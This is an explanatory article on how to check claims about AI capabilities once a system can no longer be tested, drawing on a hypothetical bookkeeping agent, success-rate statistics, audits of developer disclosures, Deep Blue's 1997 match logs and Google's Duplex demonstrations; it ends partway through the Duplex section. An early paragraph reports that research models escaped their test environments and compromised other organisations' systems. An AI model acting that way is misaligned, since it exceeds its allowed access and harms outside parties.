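# Checking AI capability milestones when the system can no longer be tested

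## What a capability claim says, and what is lost when the system is gone

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given task under stated conditions, at some success rate and with some amount of human help. Developers usually support such a claim with a demonstration, in which the system is shown at work, live or recorded, under conditions the developer largely chooses. Many remembered milestones in artificial intelligence reached the public this way. While the system is available, anyone who doubts the claim can test the system. In many cases, though, the developer has dismantled the machine, withdrawn the model, put a different one behind the same name, or never let outsiders use the system. Anyone checking the claim must then work from what remains, which may include logs, recordings, published code, outputs that can be checked on their own, later versions of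 the system, and eyewitness accounts.

The difficulty is greatest for the newest systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Science*, Thorsten Holz notes that test results for unreleased models mostly stay inside the laboratories that produce them. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz objects that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified this, which is slightly too strong. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. An outsider could therefore notice the break-in, although it took OpenAI to connect it to a particular test.

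### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a four-minute video in which its agent, Ledger, turns scans of forty receipts into a finished quarterly tax return. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps, using software tools.) Larkfield announces that Ledger can do a small firm's bookkeeping. Such announcements usually combine claims about the task, the exact system, the conditions, the success rate, the human help and the cost, and any one of these can be wrong while the other five are right.

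The announcement says Ledger can do bookkeeping, but the receipts in the video are all printed, in one language and one currency. A real firm's bookkeeping also involves handwritten slips, refunds and missing invoices. Ledger may do everything the video shows and still be unable to do that work.

The exact system is a model's weights and the scaffold around the model. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, make up a trained model. The scaffold is the surrounding prompts, tools and control code. Larkfield might film its largest model and sell a cheaper one under the name Ledger. This kind of confusion happens without any intent to deceive. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, examines the figures Anthropic published when it introduced Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The comparison scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 came from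 March 2023, and OpenAI had by then moved on to a variant named GPT-4 Turbo. Opus scored worse than that variant on more than half of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for which Chan had scores for both.

Test conditions can also change a score. Chan's July 2024 article gives a small example from the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The competitors' scores listed beside it were obtained without such a prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. The effect can be much larger for agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on a desktop computer. When they rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring program would accept, the success rate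 of an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. If Larkfield's engineers wrote Ledger's instructions while looking at those forty receipts, the video accurately records a result that no customer will get.

Ledger also gets human help when, between two cuts, an employee corrects a total it misread. The finished return is correct, but Ledger and an accountant produced it together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys 24 systems whose makers present them as able to carry out scientific research, and finds that 88% of the accompanying papers state where people step in. Only 67% give the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, and 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that could let someone else retrace a run and confirm what help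 the system had.

Cost is the easiest part of a capability claim to leave out of an announcement. A system can use more or less test-time compute, the computing power it uses while answering, and Larkfield may have had three hundred copies of Ledger work on the return and kept the answer that most of them agreed on. If that cost $2,000 and a bookkeeper charges $200, it is still true that Ledger can do the return, but the customer has no reason to use it. A single cost figure is not enough either, because cost can vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes run-to-run variation in cost and time among its twelve measures of how dependable an agent is.

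That leaves the rate of success. The video shows one finished return and gives no count of attempts.

### Five ways in which a system goes out of reach

Outsiders who have access to a working system can check a capability claim in roughly three ways. They can repeat the developer's test to measure the success rate and cost. They can vary the test, using other receipts or other wording, to learn how broadly the claim holds. They can also look for failures by trying inputs that nobody would choose for a demonstration.

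Simply repeating a test is a valuable check on a reported score. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the scores that developers reported for their own models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from independent runs. For each model, it checked whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. With a standard error of two to three percentage points, this method detects only differences of about four to six points or more. It also requires a model that somebody can still run.

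A withdrawn system is one that outsiders cannot test in the form the developer showed. What is lost depends on why they cannot test it.

Some systems can no longer be tested because they have been retired. Chan's example is OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which external researchers had no way to test by 2024. A much older one is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. After a system is retired, outsiders can still use earlier measurements, but they can't repeat the tests, vary them or look for new failures. This matters when the earlier evidence conflicts. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for code-davinci-002, but according to Chan, most people came to consider PaLM the worse model for most purposes. A new type of test might explain the difference, but nobody outside OpenAI can run one on code-davinci-002.

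A suspension also prevents testing for a limited time, and the system may come back altered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July with a new safety filter that passes blocked requests to an older model.

Replacement under the same name is harder to notice. "GPT-4" has covered a whole series of models, and Chan mentions "stealth" updates that OpenAI made without publishing new scores. OpenAI also demonstrated one version of o3 in December 2024 and released a different one the following April. Outsiders can still repeat, vary and search, but they can't tell whether their results apply to the system the claim was about. If Ledger fails on the forty receipts a year after the video, either Larkfield exaggerated or it has since switched to a weaker model,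 and the failure looks the same in both cases. A success is no more conclusive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research in general, saying that once a system has changed, later readers can neither interpret nor reproduce a study of it unless the researchers documented the system in detail.

Some AI systems are never released. In 2026, one such model from OpenAI solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Tech Policy Press notes that anyone can download these proofs and verify them in minutes. The results are therefore secure, but outsiders can't tell from a correct proof how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, and they have never been able to test it on problems of their own.

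The last situation is the staged demonstration, in which the presentation hides editing, scripting or human help that matters to the claim. Reporters raised this suspicion about the phone calls Google used to introduce its voice agent Duplex in 2018. Even if outsiders can buy the product and test it freely, they cannot repeat a performance that never took place as shown. When their own trials go worse than the recording, they cannot easily tell whether they are using the product badly or the recording was misleading.

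### One success, and the attempts nobody sees

If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all *n* trials is *p*^*n*. After such a run, the usual 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting *p*^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), so a single genuine success gives a lower bound of only 5%.

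| Successes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

So one success is compatible with a system that fails nineteen times out of twenty. Even ten correct tax returns out of ten would not rule out that Ledger gets one in four wrong. The formula can also give too high a figure, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the task. If Larkfield ran the same forty receipts ten times, the 74% applies only to those receipts, and Ledger's accuracy on the handwritten slips is still unknown.

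The table also assumes that the developer shows every trial. Suppose Ledger succeeds only 10% of the time, and Larkfield makes twenty attempts and publishes the best. Larkfield has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one success to film, and nothing in the film would be false. If Larkfield disclosed that one attempt in twenty had worked, the lower bound on the success rate would be about a quarter of one percent instead of 5%. If it doesn't disclose the number of attempts, the viewer learns only that the rate is above zero. Even a system that succeeds 1% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in two hundred attempts.

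Rare successes of this kind are a normal finding in tests of agents. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on real problems from AI research. Its agent beat the strongest baseline supplied with the problem in 1 of 15 complete runs, and finished 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. An authentic recording of the one successful run would have given a viewer the wrong idea of the other 14.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the same gap over a whole benchmark. They ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On the roughly 42% in between, a developer could have published a true recording of a success and an outsider could have seen the next attempt fail. The researchers also tested whether this inconsistency comes only from the randomness with which language models choose their words,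 by making three smaller models always take the most probable word. Two became more consistent and one became less so. For all three, the share of tasks solved in all of three runs was still lower than the average success rate.

Some newer models also show the gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers analytical tasks with several stages, Claude Sonnet 5 got 48% of one group of 48 tasks right in at least one of three attempts and 29% right in all three. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 54% and 31%. GPT-6 Astra had no gap on a different group of tasks, solving each one either in all three attempts or in none. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the kind of task, and it cannot be estimated for a withdrawn system from one recorded success. A general correction for progress would not help much either. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models released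 over 24 months, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while average success rose.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders depend on the developer's documentation for most of these parts. Two audits from 2026 tried to find out how much developers document.

Archie Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audits 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI model developers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to grade whether a reader could validate each claim from the information the developer released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The usual faults were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure and a lack of access to the setting in which the developer had run the test. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and its results depend on a rubric that Chaudhury devised. The sample is also small. Even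 if it were random, which nobody should assume, the uncertainty around the 21% figure would run from roughly 13% to 33%.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models published on Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a testing project at Stanford. On a three-point scale based on OECD principles, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Among claims about safety, only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the main figure, which accounts for chance in which claims were sampled but not for the possibility that another reader would have graded them differently. Because the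 HELM reports are not the developers' own, 38.1% is also not quite a measure of how well developers support what they publish.

The two figures measure different quantities. "Directly verifiable" and "well supported" are different standards, and they were applied to different kinds of claims, only some of which are about capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that there are not yet any generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems, which partly explains why each audit had to choose its own scale.

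Neither audit found that the remaining claims were false. Chan, who is critical of press releases, thinks that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct and that the problem is the headlines above them. The low percentages mean that readers have to take a lot on trust. This is a nuisance when the model is still available, because an outsider who does not know the developer's prompt can write another and rerun the test. Once the model is gone, a missing prompt or an unstated number of attempts may be impossible to recover.

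### Whether the test fits the claim

After a system is gone, a reader can still check whether a claim about it matches what was tested. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The third question is about validity, the degree to which the evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the brief, gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, something a tester can measure directly, and it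 is close to what the Olympiad problems test. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that can be measured only through stand-ins, so the second conclusion needs more evidence. The brief finds the same leap from test score to construct in announcements that cite GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions, as proof that a model can reason. That claim needs more evidence even if the score is completely honest and repeatable.

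Checking whether a test matches a claim requires the wording of the claim and a description of the test, both of which can outlast the model. A bad match is no reason to discard the evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues object to that habit because a test that cannot support a broad claim may support a narrower one quite well. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the term "right-scaling" for cutting a conclusion down to what the accessible evidence can support. Right-scaling would narrow Larkfield's announcement considerably. If the recording is complete and uncut, it supports the statement that Ledger turned forty printed receipts into a tax return on one occasion, after an unknown number of attempts.

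## Game records and machine logs: Deep Blue against Kasparov

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in a six-game match in New York. The machine never competed again, but the game scores and its logs survive. The game scores list every move by both players, and anyone can replay them. The logs are printouts that Deep Blue produced while it searched for its moves. During the match, Kasparov suggested that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. Nobody disputes the game scores, but they don't record who chose each move. The logs are direct evidence on that question, but they weren't made public until about three years later.

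### The machine and the match

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, each reply to that move, each answer to the reply and so on. It scores the positions at the end of these lines with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side has the better position. It plays the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible. Deep Blue did much of this on purpose-built chips. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a computer with 32 nodes and 512 chess chips, while other accounts give 30 processors and 480 chips. IBM put its speed at roughly 200 million positions a second, twice that of the version that had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996.

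The team changed the program as well as the hardware. IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time from August 1996, testing the program and improving its knowledge of chess. Development continued until close to the match. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reports that about three months before the match, the team found a bug that made the program register queens that were not on the board.

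Deep Blue lost the first game, won the second, drew the next three and won the sixth in 19 moves. It won the match 3½–2½, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The players sat on the 35th floor of a Manhattan building, while the audience watched on video screens in a ground-floor auditorium. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, officiated. IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor, and it paid the people who were supposed to be impartial. Schaeffer and Plaat consider this a fair ground for concern, but say they do not doubt the officials' integrity.

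An official at the board could confirm which moves Deep Blue's operator played and how long each took. To confirm that the machine had chosen them, an independent observer would have had to watch the computer and the people running it throughout every game. When reporters asked Kasparov whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said, "I have no idea what's happening ..." (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

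The rules allowed people to choose some of Deep Blue's moves in advance. Chess programs start from an opening book, a list of moves stored before the game. In game 6 Deep Blue gave up a knight on its eighth move and won quickly. Kasparov later said that he had invited the sacrifice because he expected a computer to decline it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes his explanation for what went wrong, that the team's grandmasters had already put the move into the book. Schaeffer and Plaat thought instead that he had played two moves in the wrong order. The game score is consistent with both explanations. Kasparov's accusation, though, was about help during a game, which the rules did not allow.

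### Moves 36 and 37 of the second game

In chess notation, "36.Qb6" means that White's queen moves to the square b6 on move 36. Deep Blue played White in game 2. After 35 moves, each side had a king, a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns, but White had much more room and Kasparov could do little except wait.

White could now play 36.Qb6, attacking Black's weak pawns, and be two pawns ahead two moves later. A two-pawn lead is often enough to win at this level. In return, Black could push a central pawn to e4, which would open lines for his inactive bishop and queen and give him threats. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article for the chess software company ChessBase, reproduces grandmaster John Nunn's analysis of the position. Nunn thought going after the pawns would be wrong, and noted that most computers of the time did so immediately.

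Deep Blue exchanged one pair of pawns (36.axb5 axb5) instead of playing 36.Qb6 and winning the pawns. It then placed its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), the square that Black's pawn needed. This left Kasparov with no counterplay, and White could take its time breaking through. The Independent's chess column reported that grandmasters watching the game had also predicted 36.Qb6.

Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move, although he could have forced a draw by moving his queen to e3. This would have led to perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the king that the opponent cannot escape. Chess players on the internet soon found the draw, and his assistants told him about it over lunch the next day. Deep Blue had missed it too, since its own last move allowed it. JBNielsen, in *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, later ran the games through the chess program Rybka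 4, giving it 30 seconds a move. In that analysis, White's advantage, measured in pawns, falls from 1.64 to −0.10 with Deep Blue's last move. The Independent's column, written after the game, still called Black's position helpless.

After game 3 Kasparov argued that a machine good enough to find 37.Be4 could not have overlooked an easy draw by perpetual check eight moves later, so perhaps people had been making some of the moves. Schaeffer and Plaat explain both moves by the depth of the search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4 instead of its usual three. It had first rated Qb6 highest, but that move "failed low", meaning that its value dropped when the program looked further ahead, so the program searched for an alternative. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find the drawbacks of Qb6, but not quite deep enough to find the perpetual check.

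This is a good explanation, and spectators could have checked part of it, because the video feed in the auditorium kept returning to the clock. They could not see the machine's scores changing, and Schaeffer and Plaat do not say how they knew about them. Kasparov's argument is weaker. A blunder at move 45 is weak evidence about who chose move 37, because a human helper could have stepped in once and then left the machine alone. Kasparov also missed the draw himself, so it is hard to call it easy.

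### Running the position on later programs

Kasparov was suspicious because he believed a computer would not play this way. Anyone with a chess program can test that belief, and people have for years.

Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, gave the position before move 36 to two leading programs of the day. Fritz 9 ran for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47. At the end, both still ranked 36.Qb6 first. Fritz ranked Deep Blue's move, 36.axb5, fourth, and Shredder ranked it second. Mader had tried to make the comparison fair. As Mader read IBM's log, Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on the move, or about 55 billion positions at an average of 130 million a second. Fritz examined about 75 billion and Shredder about 66 billion. Both programs also had newer search methods and, Mader assumed, better evaluation functions, so it seemed odd that neither chose 36.axb5.

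The printouts that Mader posted make Deep Blue's switch away from 36.Qb6 less odd. Fritz and Shredder both scored the move lower as they searched longer. Its score fell from a high of 2.00 pawns to 1.04 in Fritz, and from 1.39 to 0.52 in Shredder. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the same kind of decline in Deep Blue. A program that evaluated the position slightly differently might have switched moves where Fritz and Shredder did not. Deep Blue probably did evaluate such positions differently, because its team had worked hardest on the evaluation function, particularly for the kinds of position that computers usually misplayed.

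The result had reversed by 2015, when Silver reports that the year's top programs, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose 36.axb5. Komodo's printed analysis took two and a quarter minutes and covered 686 million positions, about an eightieth of Mader's estimate for Deep Blue. The bishop move, 37.Be4, had always been less of a puzzle. Mader already knew of programs that found it, and in the computer chess forum discussion *Deep Blue*, Corbit posted an engine analysis that settled on it after 27.7 billion positions.

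These tests show that computers can choose both moves without help, so the moves alone are not evidence of human intervention. Whether Deep Blue chose them is a separate question that the tests do not settle. Komodo 8 is a different program with almost two decades of further development behind it, so its choices are no guide to what a 1997 program would have played. One of Silver's readers made this objection. Mader's test has a similar limitation, since Deep Blue may well have found a move that Fritz 9 did not.

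In Silver's analysis, the chess engine Komodo rated 36.Qb6 as strong too, provided that White followed it with 37.Be4 instead of taking pawns. If two moves are about equally good, a small difference in scoring decides which one a program plays, so the choice says little about whether a human or a machine made it.

Silver's readers then argued about whether a human helper could have made a difference. One thought the idea absurd because no grandmaster was good enough to beat Kasparov by picking moves for the machine. Another replied that an operator who could see the program's leading candidates could have chosen the second over the first, without inventing a move. Shredder ranked 36.Qb6 first and 36.axb5 second, so an intervention might have required no more than that. The game score would be the same whether or not anyone had intervened.

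### The logs

A log can help here because it was made while the program was searching. Weber reports that at the press conference after game 6, Kasparov complained that IBM had resisted showing him the printouts. C.J. Tan, the leader of the Deep Blue team, said that the company would soon publish the logs in suitable journals. Schaeffer and Plaat quote an article for *Time* dated 26 May, in which Kasparov wrote that he still had not received the complete printouts he had asked for.

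In comments posted under his name below Silver's article, Benjamin says instead that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. He also says that IBM gave him copies in 1997. The two accounts are compatible if Kasparov saw some of the printouts and wanted the rest. Both men agree that IBM did not make the logs public at the time. According to Mader, they appeared on IBM's research website about three years after the company took the machine apart.

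Deep Blue's logs are short summaries of very long calculations. Horgan interviewed the team for *Scientific American* (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*) three weeks after the 1996 match. Tan explained that a search covered about 20 billion positions, too many to record, so the computer printed only its principal line, the sequence of moves that the program currently rates best for both sides. Benjamin says that even the programmers could use only some of a log.

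The log can still be used to check whether an operator overruled the machine. If one had done so at move 36 or 37, an accurate log would show a different move from the game score. Benjamin says that the move Deep Blue played was always the first move in its principal line just before it played. If the log is genuine, the absence of any mismatch is good evidence against this crudest kind of cheating.

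The log is weaker evidence that nobody adjusted the program during a game. Changing the evaluation function alters the search itself, so the log would still match the move played. A reader alleged that IBM could change the values Deep Blue gave to the pieces during a game. Benjamin calls this nonsense and says that the team made changes only between games, which the rules allowed. The principal lines can't settle that disagreement, though a record of every command given to the machine might have.

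The log may also not be genuine. Another of Silver's readers pointed out that IBM could have inserted the right moves before releasing the printouts. Nobody has produced evidence that it did. A forger would have had to match the times to the clock that the audience had watched, and make the lines look like the work of the program that produced the logs of the other five games. A team with the program and three years to work could probably have managed this. Forging the log on the evening of 4 May, a few hours after game 2, would have been much harder, and a copy given to a third party that night would have ruled out later editing.

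The delay also meant that many people who wanted the logs had stopped looking by the time IBM published them. In 2015, one reader commenting on Silver's article said that IBM had shredded the logs, and another said that it had never released them, although Mader had posted a link to them nine years earlier.

### Who had to prove what

Benjamin replies that IBM was indifferent. He says the company had finished with chess and only conspiracy theorists cared about the logs, and he asks why it should "have to prove a negative."

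He has a point that no document can satisfy critics who treat every document as a possible forgery, and they had nothing to support their accusation except surprise at two moves. One reader who thought Silver's article was weak proof still considered cheating unlikely, because IBM would get publicity whoever won and anyone involved could have made money by exposing the fraud. But Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after game 2 and by more than $10 over the match, and that the company valued the free publicity at $500 million. IBM therefore had a motive to win, but that is not evidence that it cheated.

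But IBM was also making a positive claim that a computer had beaten the world champion on its own. Any such claim is partly about how much humans helped, whether or not someone alleges cheating. Only IBM could have supplied the evidence, and it could have done so easily by handing the officials each log at the end of each game.

Kasparov's statements about the match varied. In the *Time* article, two weeks after he had talked about the curtain, he praised Deep Blue's play in game 2 as the machine's own achievement and possibly a revolution in computer science. He wrote of the playing conditions, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." However, the Chessprogramming wiki lists a forum post about a 2005 interview in which he accused IBM of having "committed a crime against science".

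### Why nobody reran the moves

One of Silver's readers wanted a simpler test, in which IBM would show in public that Deep Blue could find the disputed moves. IBM never did this. Outsiders lost access to the machine on the day the match ended, but it is less clear when IBM itself could no longer have run the test. Mader writes that IBM dismantled Deep Blue immediately. Benjamin says that the company wanted to use an expensive machine for something else, but gives no date. On the last day of the match, Tan was still saying that IBM would consider a third match.

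A single rerun would have been limited evidence, because the computer might have chosen a different move. Horgan asked the team in 1996 whether it always made the same move in a given position. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its principal designers, said no, and explained that even with the same program and hardware, "it might behave differently" when started again. He attributed this to the parallel search, in which many processors work at once. Small differences in timing affect what each processor examines next, and the differences can grow. Hsu was describing the 1996 machine, but its successor also searched in parallel.

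If Deep Blue had played 36.axb5 in a public rerun, doubters would have learned that it could choose that move, but they would have learned almost nothing from 36.Qb6, because the same program might have chosen differently on 4 May. A useful test would have needed many runs, a count of how often each move came up, and the version of the program that played game 2. The team made changes between games, so the version that finished the match may have been different.

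In *Time*, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days, with somebody else as organiser. Before the match, he wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent with his own representative present. Outsiders could then have compared the disputed printouts with logs whose origin they could vouch for. The match never took place. Hsu left IBM in October 1999. Gasch (1999), in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, describes a talk that month in which Hsu sought private backing for a chess card that would fit into an ordinary PC and play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports that by January Hsu had published an open letter saying that a rematch was unlikely because Kasparov had in effect withdrawn his challenge.

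### How strong six games show it to have been

Suppose that Deep Blue chose every move itself. The match still leaves its strength uncertain. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers that predict results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equally rated players expect half a point each per game, and a player rated 200 points higher expects about 0.76. An expected score of *E* per game implies a rating lead of *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)). Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.583 a game, which corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points. Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating as 2820, so the best single estimate of Deep Blue's rating is about 2880.

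That estimate is very uncertain. Deep Blue's six scores were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval of 0.583 ± 0.275, or about −140 to +310 in Elo terms. Deep Blue could therefore have been clearly weaker than Kasparov or far stronger than any human who had ever played. Even this interval is too narrow, because the method works poorly for so few games. The usual correction for small samples widens it to roughly −250 to +660.

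| Deep Blue's true strength relative to Kasparov | Chance of scoring 3½ or more in six games |
| --- | --- |
| 100 points weaker | about 10% |
| equal | about 39% |

The table assumes that about half of the games are drawn, as they were in this match, and that each game is independent of the others. The games were not really independent, since Kasparov told reporters that he never recovered from game 2, and the team could change its program overnight. Adding the 1996 games would double the sample, but those games were played against an earlier machine. Kasparov's ten-game match would also have been too short. With the same average score and mix of results, it would take about 65 games to rule out that the two were equally strong.

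The game scores also contain about 260 moves by each player, which looks like a much bigger sample. JBNielsen used the chess engine Rybka to measure the errors in all twelve games of the two matches, then converted them into ratings. For 1996, this method rated Deep Blue at 2713 and Kasparov at 2661, although Kasparov won that match 4–2. In game 2 of the 1997 match, Kasparov resigned in a drawn position. The method counted this as an error of 20 pawns and rated him at 1026 for that game, about the level of a casual player. JBNielsen advises readers not to take the experiment too seriously.

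Schaeffer and Plaat admired Deep Blue but declined to call it the best player in the world. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat other leading grandmasters, whose styles might have troubled it more. Deep Blue did not play either of two opponents proposed for it. Susan Polgar, the women's world champion, challenged IBM to a match, and the former US champion Lev Alburt offered to bet $10,000 that Deep Blue would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top 50.

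## Recordings and inquiries: demonstrations of voice agents

Officials and an audience watched Kasparov's games live, but the public had only recordings when Google introduced Duplex in May 2018. Duplex phones businesses and books appointments in a human-sounding voice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two of its calls at the company's developer conference. In one, Duplex made an appointment at a hair salon. In the other, a woman at a restaurant said reservations weren't needed for that day and time, so Duplex didn't make one. Pichai had told the audience that they would hear the Google Assistant "actually calling a real salon".

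Listeners could reasonably wonder whether Google had edited the recordings, whether it had arranged the calls with the businesses, and whether the calls were typical. Each question needs its own evidence, because an unedited call can still be prearranged, and a call that surprises the business can still be unusually successful. The original audio would reveal any cuts. The person who answered the phone knows whether the call was a surprise, but not how Duplex's other calls went. To find that out, an outsider needs a count of all the calls or a chance to place new ones.

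### What Google put in writing

*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), the technical post that accompanied the announcement, described its sample calls as "conversations between a fully automatic computer system and real businesses". According to the post, Duplex could hold a conversation only in "closed domains", narrow types of call for which Google had trained it in depth. It completed most tasks alone, but when it recognised one it could not complete, such as an unusually complicated appointment, it signalled to a human operator, who could finish the job. While Duplex was learning a new type of call, experienced operators monitored it and could change what it did in real time.

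This is more than many developers disclose about human help, but the post doesn't give the number of calls or a success rate. "The majority" of tasks could mean 51% or 99%. "Fully automatic" is much more definite, but it applies only to the examples Google chose to publish.

### Whether Google edited the recordings

The news site Axios soon asked whether the recordings had been cut. In *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo*, Dan Primack noted that neither business gave its name when it answered the phone. The salon said "Hello, how can I help you?" and the restaurant said much the same. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, some in Google's home town, and every one gave its name immediately. Most also had audible background noise, such as hair dryers or plates, which the recordings lacked. Neither business on the recordings asked for a phone number or other contact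 details.

The missing names are the best of these clues. If 24 out of 24 businesses give their names, the 95% upper bound on the share that don't is about 12%. Two randomly chosen calls would then both lack a name at most about 1.4% of the time. That is unlikely enough to need an explanation, but cutting a second or two from each recording would explain it, and would not mean that anyone had staged the calls. The other clues are weaker because some of the businesses Axios called were also quiet, and the restaurant took no booking, so it had no reason to ask for a phone number.

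Axios asked Google to name the businesses and promised in writing not to identify them publicly. It also asked whether Google had edited either call, even if only to remove a name. A spokeswoman declined to name the businesses. She said she would check about the editing but had not answered when Axios published its article.

Bloomberg then reported, citing its own sources, that Google had edited the recordings. According to PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*, the purpose was to hide the names of the businesses. SlashGear's *New Google Duplex Details Keep Sneaking Out* (2018) treats the same report more cautiously and calls it unclear what Google had removed. Removing a name would leave the capability claim intact, but removing half a minute in which Duplex misunderstood the receptionist would make the system look better than it was. Only the original audio could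 show which Google had done.

Google's silence is poor evidence of staging, because the company may have had other reasons for it. California law requires anyone recording a call to tell the other people on it. The technology blogger John Gruber (2018) suggested that Google had made genuine calls to businesses and recorded them without consent, in which case answering questions about the calls might have exposed it to legal trouble.

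### Whether the businesses expected the calls

Google's technical post ended with a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating in a restaurant. The caption said Duplex had booked the meal. Gruber asked his Twitter followers which restaurant it was, and they took 22 minutes to identify it as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California. One reader had noticed the sign of the sushi restaurant next door, reflected in the glass of a picture above the engineers' heads.

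A reporter from the news site Mashable phoned Hong's Gourmet, where an employee called Victor confirmed that Duplex had made the booking. When the reporter asked whether Google had warned the restaurant in advance, Victor replied, "no, of course no," then became nervous and hung up. He later told PhoneArena that Google had promised to keep the restaurant's name private. PhoneArena doesn't report when Google made this promise. If it was before the booking, the call was not a surprise, contrary to what Victor told Mashable.

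Mashable and PhoneArena both mistakenly presented this as an answer to Axios. As Gruber's *Linked List* (2018) points out, Hong's Gourmet had nothing to do with the two calls that Pichai played. The restaurant in the call played on stage took no reservation, so the engineers' meal could not have come from that call. Victor's statements are fairly good evidence that Duplex had booked a table at one real restaurant without warning. They are only indirect evidence that the calls played on stage were genuine, because a company that can make genuine calls has less need to fake them.

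### Whether the calls were typical

In late June Google let reporters talk to Duplex. According to *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018), the company took over a Thai restaurant in New York and a hummus shop near its Californian headquarters for a day. Google staff asked the reporters for a time and a party size and typed these into a computer. The phone then rang, and a reporter answered as if working there.

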